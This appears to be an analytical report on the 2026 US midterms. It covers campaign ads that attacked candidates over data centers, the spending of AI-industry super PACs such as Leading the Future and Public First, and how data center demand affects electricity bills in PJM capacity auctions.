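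**Hinojosa and Abbott, Texas governor.** Fortune (2026) reported in July that Hinojosa told a crowd of about 160 in Amarillo that Texas was "the wild west of data centers", and that the richest men in the world owned the centers while everyone else paid. In August her campaign released "Abbott Intelligence", which is probably the chatbot ad. The campaign's notice, *Hinojosa Releases Data Center Ad Targeting Rural Markets* (2026), describes a 30-second spot and a six-figure purchase of cable time in places such as Lubbock, Amarillo and San Angelo. The ad attacks Abbott for accepting more than $20 million from donors with major stakes in data centers.

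Hinojosa chose rural markets because Abbott's supporters there were unhappy. Her campaign promoted the ad by excerpting a Politico story in *Hinojosa Releases Data Center Ad as Abbott Bleeds Support from Rural Texans* (2026). Shawn Nanny, a Republican county commissioner in West Texas, told Politico that data centers and a planned $33 billion expansion of transmission lines "broke the camel's back". Some of the anger was therefore about power lines, not only the data centers named in the ad.

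She could point to much in Abbott's record. In November 2025 he said Texas would be "the epicenter of AI development" as Google announced a $40 billion investment there. The Texas Tribune traced the state's sales tax exemption for data centers to 2013, before he became governor, but lawmakers expanded it for larger projects in 2015, during his first term.

Abbott responded in June by telling the state's utility commission to make data centers pay for all of their own electrical infrastructure. He also called for repeal of the tax exemption, and on August 3 he ordered regulators to approve no new grid connections for data centers until they had finished an audit. The order covers only grid connections, and The Texas Tribune noted that developers were increasingly planning power plants wired directly to their own buildings, so PBS overstated the order when it described it as a pause on construction.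 Abbott blamed the companies for the backlash, telling reporters that they had failed to work with state and local governments and "basically dug their own graves".

At least 43 companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, then endorsed the audit. Hinojosa said this proved the rules "were written for them, not for Texans", while Abbott's press secretary said it proved the governor's standards were working. An energy lawyer who has represented large industrial companies explained the endorsements differently, saying the companies were already dealing with many of these issues because of the public backlash. Jim Henson, who directs the Texas Politics Project, a polling program, called the exchange "performative on everybody's part".

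Hinojosa wanted Abbott to declare a moratorium by emergency order until the legislature met in January. He could also have called a special session at any time. He preferred to wait until after the election, which was the best support for her prediction that he would change his mind the day after it.

Annie Andrews, a doctor and the Democratic nominee for Senate in South Carolina, called her opponent, Senator Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Newsweek said the ads portrayed Graham as the president's puppet, more interested in promoting data centers than in lowering the cost of living. Andrews's campaign also built a website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), around Graham's remarks "We have to have data centers" and "I just said I'm for data centers".

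The site accuses Graham of supporting, as one of her first acts in the Senate, a bill with nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for data centers. It also says a pro-AI super PAC spent over $1.1 million to "install their puppet". No other campaign discussed here came as close to the Guardian's description of Big Tech as a villain.

At a news conference on October 22, Graham accused Andrews of misleading voters with her ads, according to WSOC-TV's *South Carolina Senate race heats up over campaign advertisement disputes* (2026). Four days later the New York Times reported that the data center industry was spending on elections for the first time and that its first goal was to elect Graham, as quoted in Political Wire's *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry* (2026). Andrews was already calling Graham the industry's puppet. The two nominees for governor of Ohio had moved closer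 on data centers, but Andrews and Graham remained divided, WSOC-TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews' victory in South Carolina* (2026) reported the day after the vote.

### Republicans against Democrats

**Tiffany and Crowley, Wisconsin governor.** Representative Tom Tiffany, a close ally of Trump, had expected to run against Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist who demanded a moratorium. Democrats narrowly chose David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive, instead. *Republicans scramble to remake their stance on data centers* (Weigel, 2026) reports that Tiffany's campaign quickly began calling Crowley "Data Center David" and circulated a 2025 clip in which he supported making Wisconsin an "AI and data hub". Some of the progressives who had supported Hong shared Tiffany's posts and condemned Crowley.

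The clip was real, but the label exaggerated how much the two men disagreed. Crowley told Weigel before the primary that the state shouldn't stop a town from welcoming a data center on the site of, say, a factory that closed 20 years ago. He wanted the companies to run on renewable power and pay the full cost of grid upgrades. Tiffany also wanted local input and wanted the companies to pay for their electricity. Neither supported a moratorium. A few months earlier, Tiffany had called data centers "exciting new technology".

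Unlike Husted, Crowley fought back on television. One of his ads said to "make them pay" as the caption "Big Tech" appeared on screen. Believe in Wisconsin, the outside group supporting him, spent $634,795 in August on an ad promising that he would stop AI data centers from making energy bills "skyrocket".

In the Pennsylvania governor's race, Republican challenger Stacy Garrity accused Governor Josh Shapiro of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers and ran an ad about "data centers in our backyards". Shapiro had welcomed them. In June 2025 he said he was "proud" of Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on data centers in Pennsylvania, which he called the largest private investment in the state's history. That year he also said Pennsylvania was "all in on AI".

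On August 18, 2026, Shapiro, who had courted Amazon, signed an executive order that he said imposed the "strictest guardrails in the nation" against "predatory developers". He didn't deny having changed his position, and said he had heard from Pennsylvanians "loud and clear". He then ran a television ad calling Garrity the "number one fan of data centers". Her campaign could afford only a small fraction of his airtime, so his accusation probably reached more viewers than hers.

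In all six of these races the accuser belonged to the party that did not hold the office. This makes sense because governors and their allies had spent years recruiting data centers, and their opponents could quote their speeches and press releases. Weigel similarly argued that each party was turning populist in states where it wanted to take power back, not where it already had control. His rule fits the accusations well but policy less well, because Abbott, Shapiro and Ramaswamy all proposed tighter rules in states where their own party held the governorship.

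### When both sides ran against data centers

Florida's nominees for governor both advertised against data centers but disagreed about how far to go. Donalds told a college audience in February that Florida should avoid what happened in northern Virginia, where a data center could be across from someone's front door. He presented himself as a realist in a primary against candidates who wanted strict limits or a ban. Weigel reported that Donalds drew criticism for accepting donations from tech companies before he adopted the positions of the departing governor, Ron DeSantis, who had signed a law letting communities reject data centers.

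At an event in August, Donalds brought up the subject himself. He defended AI as important to the country's competitiveness, but told the audience he didn't want a data center near their homes or his own. He opposed a yearlong moratorium, while Jolly, a former Republican congressman, wanted one until the state had studied the effects. That difference was larger than the one in Wisconsin, though viewers who saw only the ads might not have noticed it.

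In Michigan, Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee, went further and endorsed a one-year statewide moratorium in August. Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026) presented this as part of the reaction to the memo in which the Senate Republicans' campaign committee warned that Husted could lose his seat over data centers. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee, had already called for state and federal moratoriums and held a rally outside the data center that OpenAI and Oracle were building in Saline Township. Rogers's endorsement removed much of the difference between the two candidates on the issue, at least for the next year.

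Lawrence's House race in Michigan was more openly hostile. He won the Democratic nomination on an anti-data center message and immediately made an ad attacking the Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett. Barrett answered with an ad claiming to have "stood up to my own party" by voting against giving tax dollars to data centers. He also attacked "big tech billionaires" and introduced a bill to preserve local control over the projects. Lawrence called the ad "outrageous" and said voters wouldn't accept half measures. The day before the ad began, Barrett campaigned with the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, who warned that a broad moratorium was "kind of a dangerous prospect".

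Otterbein and Thompson didn't describe the ads in the $4 million state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs, but both parties probably campaigned against data centers there, since almost nobody advertised in favor of them.

Candidates in the same party also accused each other. In suburban Missouri, the two leading Republican candidates for county executive spent their entire television budgets promising to stop data centers, and each said the other was beholden to developers, according to Legis1. This was probably the race in St. Charles County, where AdImpact recorded about $100,000 in negative ads against Bill Eigel.

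### Trump and the divided Republicans

Trump kept supporting data centers as others retreated. In August he told reporters, "If I were a governor, I would want data centers so badly." He argued that the projects would create jobs and bring in enough revenue for a state to cut its other taxes. In a social media post the same month, he wrote that communities should reject data centers only if they want to end up "backwards and poor". The rest of the post, which Lumetta quotes in *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*, ends with "let Data Reign".

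His other reason was the AI race with China. His administration was helping companies connect data centers to power plants and high-voltage lines, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). A president might care about that race more than a county does, because the county has to live with the noise and traffic while most of the benefit from beating China, if there is one, goes to people elsewhere.

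Trump conceded that data centers "could use a little public relations help". In March the White House had introduced a voluntary "ratepayer protection pledge", under which companies promise to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades that their projects need. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and many others signed it, as did 23 governors, all Republicans. The offices of Shapiro and Wisconsin's Democratic governor, Tony Evers, said the White House had never contacted them about it.

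The pledge gave Republicans a message that didn't contradict the president. An anonymous Republican operative told NPR that the most popular answer the party had found was that data centers were acceptable "as long as they pay for their own energy". In his ad, Donalds promised a "ratepayer protection plan" and presented it as standing with Trump. Husted cited a White House event where AI executives promised to cover their facilities' electricity costs.

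Other Republicans wanted more distance. As early as December 2025, *Data center boom creates political conundrum for the GOP* (Portuondo, 2025) named Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri among the party's most outspoken national critics of data centers. Abbott had signed the pledge, but by late August Fortune (2026) described an "unusual public rift" between him and Trump. Gray wanted a federal ban. Republicans could therefore find a prominent ally for almost any position, which made it hard for the party to run on one national message.

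The party also quarreled over who should defend the industry. In its memo, the Senate committee told AI companies to explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one". A Republican operative told Axios that the committee should stop trying to "shake down" tech companies and spend what it had already raised from them. Hochul called the committee's appeal "tone deaf" and said it wasn't a senator's job to tell companies how to market their products.

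Outside the party, some of the most effective defenders of data centers were construction workers. Levy reported that union members often went to packed town meetings to answer complaints about data centers, which technology executives rarely did. Axios reported that Build American AI, a pro-industry nonprofit, argued that the country could lead the world in AI while protecting families and the environment. Almost no candidate was willing to make either group's case in an ad.

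### How the two parties' messages differed

Michael Franz, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told NPR that data centers gave Democrats a way to raise environmental concerns as well as affordability, and gave Republicans a way to oppose "a system that doesn't care about you". The ads quoted here only partly fit that description, because Democrats talked more about billionaires and tax breaks than about the environment, and several Republicans talked about utility bills.

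The parties differed more clearly in whom they blamed. Democrats could connect a local data center to a Republican opponent, Big Tech and Trump in one ad. House Majority PAC, which supports House Democrats, attacked Representative Mike Turner of Ohio for voting for Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, which Tech Oversight says sped up data center construction in the state. Tiffany could attack Crowley for praising data centers, but attacking everyone who praised them would have meant attacking Trump. Republican ads against Democrats therefore tended to focus on one person's record. Barrett, who attacked "big tech billionaires," was an exception, and he had to present himself as defying his own party.

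The parties' remedies overlapped much more. Talarico and Abbott both wanted to repeal the Texas tax exemption, make data centers pay for their grid connections and require cooling systems that reuse water. Talarico admitted he didn't know the details of Abbott's plan but said he was willing to work with him. Weigel saw a bipartisan consensus forming on tax breaks and electricity costs, though he doubted it would outlast the election.

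Democrats were more likely to want a moratorium. Hinojosa, Jolly, El-Sayed and Lawrence all did, as did the party's nominees for Texas lieutenant governor, comptroller and agriculture commissioner. But Talarico and Crowley did not, while the Republicans Rogers and Ramaswamy did, so party did not reliably predict a candidate's position. Democrats' plans also included measures that Republicans usually left out. Hinojosa would have required data centers to hire union workers and barred them from using nondisclosure agreements to hide how much water and power they use. Crowley demanded renewable energy, while many Republicans didn't want the industry to pay for more wind and solar power.

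### Did the ads match the candidates' platforms?

In August the Washington Post published an analysis of what candidates had written about AI on their campaign websites. Websites are a useful check on the ads because they cost little and have room for a full position, rather than thirty seconds aimed at a target audience. The Post found candidates in 40 percent of races, across 45 states, who listed AI and data centers as issues, according to Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism*. Morse told PBS that data centers made up by far the largest share of the AI policies discussed, so candidates were raising the subject outside their ads too.

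Gizmodo also broke down each topic by party. On data centers, Democrats accounted for 84 percent and Republicans for 16 percent, a ratio of about five to one. (Gizmodo's wording suggests that these are the shares of each party's candidates who raised the topic, but every pair adds up to 100, so they are more likely each party's share of the mentions.) In Greenwood's count of digital campaigns, Democrats led by only about 1.4 to one. Republicans were apparently much more willing to buy ads about data centers than to include data center policies in their platforms.

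The difference is partly due to timing, because Greenwood's count ran to late September and many Republicans changed their position in August or later. The Post's counting method may also have contributed, since one candidate with a long AI platform could account for many mentions. El-Sayed, for example, had a detailed page on AI and a separate policy document on data centers.

Republicans wrote about AI on their websites, but mostly about different aspects of it than in their ads. They accounted for 76 percent of the website mentions of China and national security, the subject behind Trump's main strategic argument for building more data centers. Republicans argued on their websites that America must win the AI race, but in their ads they almost never used Trump's argument and instead presented the data centers needed to win that race as a menace. Individual Republicans may have been consistent,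 since the ones writing about China weren't necessarily the ones advertising against data centers.

Democrats' websites were less one-sided than their ads. The party accounted for 70 percent of the mentions of AI's broad benefits and 90 percent of the mentions of its broad harms, partly because Democrats wrote more about AI in general.

Morse said the parties had not yet settled on a position on AI, so you couldn't predict a candidate's stance from how liberal or conservative they were, as you could on abortion or immigration. On August 26 she told PBS that her colleague Jeremy Merrill had found that Republicans became more negative than positive about data centers only in the previous few weeks, after Democrats had. That supports the view that Republicans were following Democrats. Brookings's account, in which Republicans' online posts were more negative than Democrats', could still be right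 if Republicans turned against data centers later but then went further. Abbott, Rogers and Ramaswamy all made their biggest moves in August, after Democrats in their states had called for tougher rules or a moratorium.

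## Were candidates really backed by the AI industry?

Some candidates in both parties did have AI money behind them, but the sums were modest by 2026 standards, and much of the money paid for a fight within the industry. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. That is about 2 percent of the $3.69 billion that all outside groups spent on congressional races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), which uses Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. The AI groups most heavily supported Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who wanted stricter rules for AI companies.

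### Two networks with opposite aims

The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state AI laws. It funds Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, Stan reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by the news site The Intercept. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) also names Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI startup Perplexity among the donors.

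In April the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But a tracker of FEC filings run by Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter on the tech industry, showed only $75.8 million for the three super PACs by July. The rest may have been pledges, or money for the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Announcing a large total helped the network because it wanted to discourage politicians from opposing it.

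Public First began a few months later as a counterweight and wants stronger safeguards. It also has a Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and a Republican one, Defending Our Values. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, for The Intercept, that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind these super PACs, on the condition that none of it go to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million separately. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, found that the nonprofit had also received $30 million from undisclosed sources.

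The public therefore can't see who paid for most of Public First's campaign spending. Anthropic's condition keeps its money out of the ads but leaves the nonprofit free to spend more of its other money on elections. It's fair to say that Anthropic funds the network, but the records don't establish that it paid for any particular ad.

Common Dreams (2026) cites a February New York Times report that Meta would spend $65 million on the elections, with one super PAC for AI-friendly Democrats and another for AI-friendly Republicans. By late June, Meta's committees had spent $1.9 million, while two dormant ones held $65 million between them. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta was also funding super PACs to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and that Google had joined it in backing another for California's legislative races. The $79 million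 total covers only House and Senate seats, so it excludes spending on state races.

Two smaller groups sided with the regulators. Democratic operatives formed Guardrails Alliance in June to oppose Leading the Future. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that the group's backers include current and former OpenAI employees and John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. OpenAI's president and some of its staff were therefore funding opposite sides. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funded the other group, You Can Push Back. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also lists a conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, that spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates.

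| Group | Position on AI regulation | Known spending on 2026 races |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Light, under one federal law | $24.7 million by July (Citation Needed); about $10 million in the general election (Stan) |
| Public First network | Stronger safeguards | $20.8 million by July (Citation Needed); $1.1 million in the general election by October 26 (Bot Mutiny) |
| Meta's committees | Light | $1.9 million by late June (*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*) |
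| You Can Push Back | Stronger | Nearly $3 million in two races (Michigan Public, White) |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger | About $900,000 in two races (Arizona Capitol Times, White) |

Most of the money was spent before the general election campaign began. Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in primaries. That was about 6.5 percent of the $777 million in outside money that PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) counted for congressional primaries. Even if the rest of the $79 million all went to the general election, it would be less than 1 percent of the $3.2 billion that outside groups spent there. AI super PACs were a minor presence in most races when most of the ads calling candidates pawns of AI aired.

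### Tech money and the two parties

The AI super PACs divided their money fairly evenly between the parties, though the balance varied by state. By July, according to Citation Needed, Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. Public First had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $4.7 million supporting Republicans. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm accounted for more than three quarters of AI-related PAC spending in congressional races through mid-March, and Leading the Future had backed only Republicans there, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

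Personal giving by the industry's richest people was much more lopsided. The Guardian reported earlier that in the previous election cycle about $240 million in tech money went to Republicans and $52 million to Democrats. *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, gave around $445 million in 2026, about one and a half times that combined total. Musk had given only $90 million of that by late July, when *Billionaires are flooding the midterms with cash* (Lake, 2026) found that nearly 80 percent of all billionaire money was backing Republicans.

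Nobody seems to have published a 2026 total for tech donors comparable to the Guardian's older one. The closest substitute is Semblen's finding that the 25 largest individual donors to outside groups gave at least $849 million to the Republican side and $173 million to the Democratic side. That ratio of almost five to one is about the same as the Guardian's, but the list includes people who made their money in other industries. The ratio also depends heavily on Musk. If nearly all of his money is in the Republican figure, the other donors favored Republicans by a little over two to one.

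*Tech titans, crypto moguls dominate US midterm money race*, an Agence France-Presse analysis in Hürriyet Daily News, found that the biggest donors gave to both parties and to groups that want less regulation of AI and cryptocurrency. Democrats also had plenty of outside money from other sources. Across all donors, Semblen counted $1.91 billion on the Republican side and $1.71 billion on the Democratic side. So the claim that tech billionaires were paying for the other party's campaign was much truer when Democrats made it than when Republicans did. None of this shows that Musk or anyone else gave because of data centers.

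Voters could also easily mistake crypto money for AI money. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counts $250 million for crypto and AI super PACs together, of which $170 million came from the crypto side. More than $64 million of the crypto money went to stopping Sherrod Brown in Ohio and helping Senator Jon Husted. That support came from the crypto industry, not the AI industry featured in Brown's ads. The Intercept found that, as of October 26, Leading the Future hadn't put money into any competitive general election race except Darline Graham's in South Carolina, so it had apparently spent nothing on Husted's.

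### Alex Bores and ads that leave out AI

The two networks mostly avoided mentioning AI in their ads and stayed out of each other's races, according to a syndicated report on ArcaMax. They opposed each other in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Democrats held a primary in June to replace the retiring Representative Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, a state legislator and former Palantir data scientist. That was nearly all the network had spent against candidates by July.

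Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future supported the final version, after Governor Kathy Hochul had weakened its reporting requirements and penalties, but still opposed Bores for having pushed a tougher one. An ad explaining the donors' real objection would have been hard to fit into thirty seconds. It could also have helped Bores, because many Manhattan Democrats probably wanted tougher rules for AI companies themselves.

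The network wanted to reach both voters and other politicians, which helps explain why its ads were silent about AI. The ads could give voters any reason to reject a candidate, while politicians could learn from the news why the money had been spent. Sledge traces the method to Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules and reward those who didn't. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* notes that crypto ads also don't try to persuade voters that crypto matters.

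By the autumn, AI super PACs had another reason to keep quiet. Bot Mutiny reports that Data for Progress surveyed over 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states, and about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew was backed by an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll, and people readily say such things about any special interest, so the true effect is surely smaller. But the result would still discourage a super PAC from talking about its donors. One exception was an ad from Alliance for a Better Future in the Kansas Senate race, which promoted AI openly. Even this ad used a more familiar villain, warning, according to White, that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate the technology "for their benefit".

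Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, who finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Bores had told CNN in February that the attacks were helping him, because constituents wrote that they had never heard of him before the super PAC's text messages. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that favors AI safety laws, made the same argument after the vote in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He said Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved and ended up within a few thousand votes of winning.

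That account leaves out the money spent supporting Bores. Public First spent about $15 million backing him, according to Stan, or roughly $13 million if Sledge's combined figure of $21.3 million for the two networks is right. Larsen's group added nearly $2 million. Bores had considerably more AI-related money behind him than against him, and heavy advertising in his favor could explain his rise as well as a backlash could. An opponent could also have called him the AI industry's best-funded candidate in the country, which would have been accurate but very misleading.

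### Checking the ads against the filings

Annie Andrews's website attributed $1.1 million in South Carolina's Senate race to a pro-AI super PAC, but that figure was far too low by Election Day. According to Stan, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham. White counts nearly $4.1 million in AI money from Graham's primary runoff through the general election. A figure of $4.5 million also circulated. The totals may differ because of which late reports each count included.

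Andrews was right about the money, and Graham did support data centers. But the word "puppet" implies that she took that position because of the spending. The super PACs may instead have chosen her because she already held it.

In North Carolina's 1st District, an ad in Tech Oversight's collection attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout over support from AI super PACs. The claim was accurate but incomplete. White found that Leading the Future had spent $509,000 supporting her in the primary. In the general election, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her and may have paid for the ad. By the time voters chose between Buckhout and the Democrat Don Davis, groups set up to influence AI policy had spent more opposing her than supporting her.

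Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor of Florida, is a more awkward case. His allies' ads promised to protect families from data centers, while Leading the Future had funded a PAC supporting his campaign, according to WYSU. Viewers might reasonably have wanted to know about that funding. But the ads and the funding aren't necessarily in conflict, because Leading the Future's main goal is a federal AI law that overrides state laws, and a governor can keep data centers away from homes without getting in the way of that.

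Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan ran an ad against "big tech billionaires", but he had accepted substantial contributions from Big Tech executives and voted to stop states from regulating AI, according to In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*. Two organizers whose group had canvassed in Michigan wrote the opinion piece, which doesn't give the amounts. If they are right, his vote is better evidence of where he stood than the donations are.

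Several of the best-known accusations can't be checked in federal filings, because candidates for governor report their donations to state authorities. These include Gina Hinojosa's claim that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had taken $20 million from donors with stakes in data centers. They also include the Republican attacks on David Crowley in Wisconsin and Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania, though those relied mostly on the two Democrats' statements in favor of data centers.

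### Donations and independent spending

Ads often blur the difference between money a candidate accepts and money that other people spend. Cameron notes that an individual may give a candidate at most $3,500 per election. The candidate knows who gave the money, can return it, and decides how to use it. The candidate has no such control over a super PAC's spending.

The two kinds of money also differ in size. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, received $326,784 in direct contributions from donors tied to crypto and AI, according to White, in *Election results*. Super PACs from the two industries spent $2.8 million supporting him, nearly all of it in his primary. An opponent could fairly say that Torres "took" the direct contributions, but the super PAC spending shows at most that these industries wanted him in Congress.

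The filings show which candidates the super PACs' money supported, but not necessarily which consultants and ad makers worked on both these campaigns and others. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to The Intercept. Think Big, one of its two affiliates, reported paying $21.3 million to one of these companies, Lantern Production Consultants, for a wide range of services. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC in May that this hid the real recipients. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that the practice accounted for over 90 percent of the two affiliates' spending. Leading the Future says its practices are legal. The commission didn't have enough members to rule on the complaint.

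### How the industry answered the backlash

In August, the National Republican Senatorial Committee warned AI companies about Husted's seat in a memo headlined "Ohio Data Center Risk", which described data centers as Brown's "de facto opponent". A Fox News poll the week before had Brown ahead by eight points. AI executives and leading Republicans told Axios that their private polls showed data centers were about as popular as spent nuclear waste.

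The memo is evidence of a close relationship between the party and the industry, since a campaign committee doesn't normally share its private strategic worries with companies it has no ties to. But it doesn't show that the industry was in charge, because the committee was asking the companies for help and above all wanted them to fix their own reputation.

Axios reported that tech companies were already hurrying to put together media campaigns, and at the end of August Build American AI announced a multimillion-dollar push for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. An issue campaign let the industry argue its case in those states without attaching itself to a candidate, who might not have welcomed the association. It also hid the donors, because Build American AI is Leading the Future's nonprofit, not one of its super PACs.

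The industry became more cautious about backing candidates. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million in the general election by October 26, and its latest report at that point showed $34 million in cash. About 31 percent of the spending, or $2.3 million, went to competitive races, which in practice meant Graham's. Public First had started spending on the general election only a few days earlier.

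Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for limits on money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data center buildout. A spokesperson for Public First claimed that the biggest backers of its rival, Leading the Future, were "walking away", though Public First has an interest in saying so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

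Embarrassment is probably only part of the explanation. In a safe district the primary decides who goes to Congress, and a few million dollars have much more effect in a low-turnout primary than in a Senate race where both parties are spending heavily. White describes a "back the winners" strategy among crypto super PACs, which give modest sums to candidates who are sure to win, to reward their loyalty and improve the PACs' win rates. Leading the Future's preference for safe seats looks similar. It might have favored those seats even if voters had loved data centers, though perhaps it would have spent more.

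### What the money can show about influence

The donors say they want to elect people who agree with them. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, said the network was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that the industry argues a growing patchwork of state rules could slow AI development. Public First says it supports strong advocates of regulation.

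Critics see business motives on both sides. Bores told NOTUS that $100 million was like a venture capital investment for these donors, because their returns could run to trillions. White told Michigan Public that the fight mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, and some critics suspect that the rules Anthropic favors would benefit its business. These explanations can all be true, and the donors may also be sincere, since people who have bet their careers on a technology tend to believe in the policies that would help it.

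If donors choose candidates who already agree with them, a candidate's later agreement is weak evidence that the money had influence. A change of position after the money arrived would be stronger evidence, but the clearest shifts of 2026 were toward restricting data centers. Alliance for a Better Future spent just over $1 million backing Mike Rogers for Senate in Michigan, and Rogers endorsed a one-year moratorium on data centers. Abbott, whom Hinojosa accused of taking millions from data center interests, froze grid connections for data centers. Fear of voters seems to have mattered more to both men than gratitude to donors, at least until the election. Neither case tells us much about influence over AI regulation, which is the super PACs' main concern and gets less public attention than data center construction.

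Donation records are also a poor guide to influence that works through fear. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' leverage came from lawmakers' belief that the PACs could end their careers, and Leading the Future copied that model. If a legislator quietly drops an AI bill to avoid being targeted as Bores was, donation records won't show it.

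## Were the ads right about electricity bills, tax breaks, water and jobs?

Judging whether data centers raise electricity bills, drain water supplies or bring jobs requires evidence beyond campaign filings, which show who paid to elect a candidate. The ads' claims about bills were best supported in Ohio, Pennsylvania and the other states on the same power grid.

### How a data center can raise or lower a household's bill

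Only about 30 to 50 percent of a household's electricity bill pays for the supply of electricity, the Yale economist Kenneth Gillingham told PolitiFact for its fact-check *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (McCullough, 2026). The rest covers high-voltage transmission lines, local wires and taxes, and data centers can affect most of it.

On the supply side, data centers raise bills largely through the capacity market, which pays power plants to be available. PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia, including Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia. It forecasts the highest demand in a future year and holds an auction in which plant owners offer capacity. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, and every accepted plant gets the same price. If the forecast rises and few new plants are available,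 the price goes up for existing plants too, and households pay more for capacity they were already using.

New supply has been slow to arrive. PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 gigawatts by 2030, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a New Jersey state report. Yet the July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 megawatts (half a gigawatt) of new or upgraded capacity, Power Magazine reported. The forecast peak had grown by about 2,000 megawatts since the previous auction.

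Data centers also need substations and high-voltage lines. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told McCullough that utilities generally spread the cost of these over all their customers, and he put the spending on delivery in the tens of billions of dollars. Ohio's utilities have cited data center growth when asking to raise their delivery rates. Some approved requests could add $10 a month to bills in the coming years, according to a researcher at Policy Matters Ohio, a liberal-leaning think tank. When PolitiFact checked a Florida candidate's claims, it found that utilities and regulators keep data centers' rates from public view, which makes it hard to measure how much of a utility's spending ends up on household bills.

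A data center can also lower bills, because much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Suppose a hypothetical utility spends $1 billion a year on its grid and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so grid costs are 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another billion kilowatt-hours. Grid costs fall to about 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour if serving it requires $50 million a year in new equipment, but rise to about 10.9 cents if it requires $200 million. Whether bills rise or fall therefore depends on how much spare capacity the grid already had.

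Asa Watten of EPRI, a research institute that utilities largely fund, co-wrote a study that linked data center growth to electricity prices about 6 percent lower at the state level, Fortune (2026) reported. Watten attributed this mostly to economies of scale. The pattern may not continue, and it would probably weaken where grids have run short of spare capacity.

### What the market monitor found in PJM

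Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, estimates how much data centers add to charges by comparing each auction with a version that leaves out their demand. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four main auctions, or 46 percent.

The table combines the monitor's estimates with the prices in the New Jersey report. The 2025/26 total and both dollar figures for 2026/27 follow from the monitor's other numbers by simple arithmetic.

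| Delivery year, starting June 1 | Price per megawatt-day | Total charges | Due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | | |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

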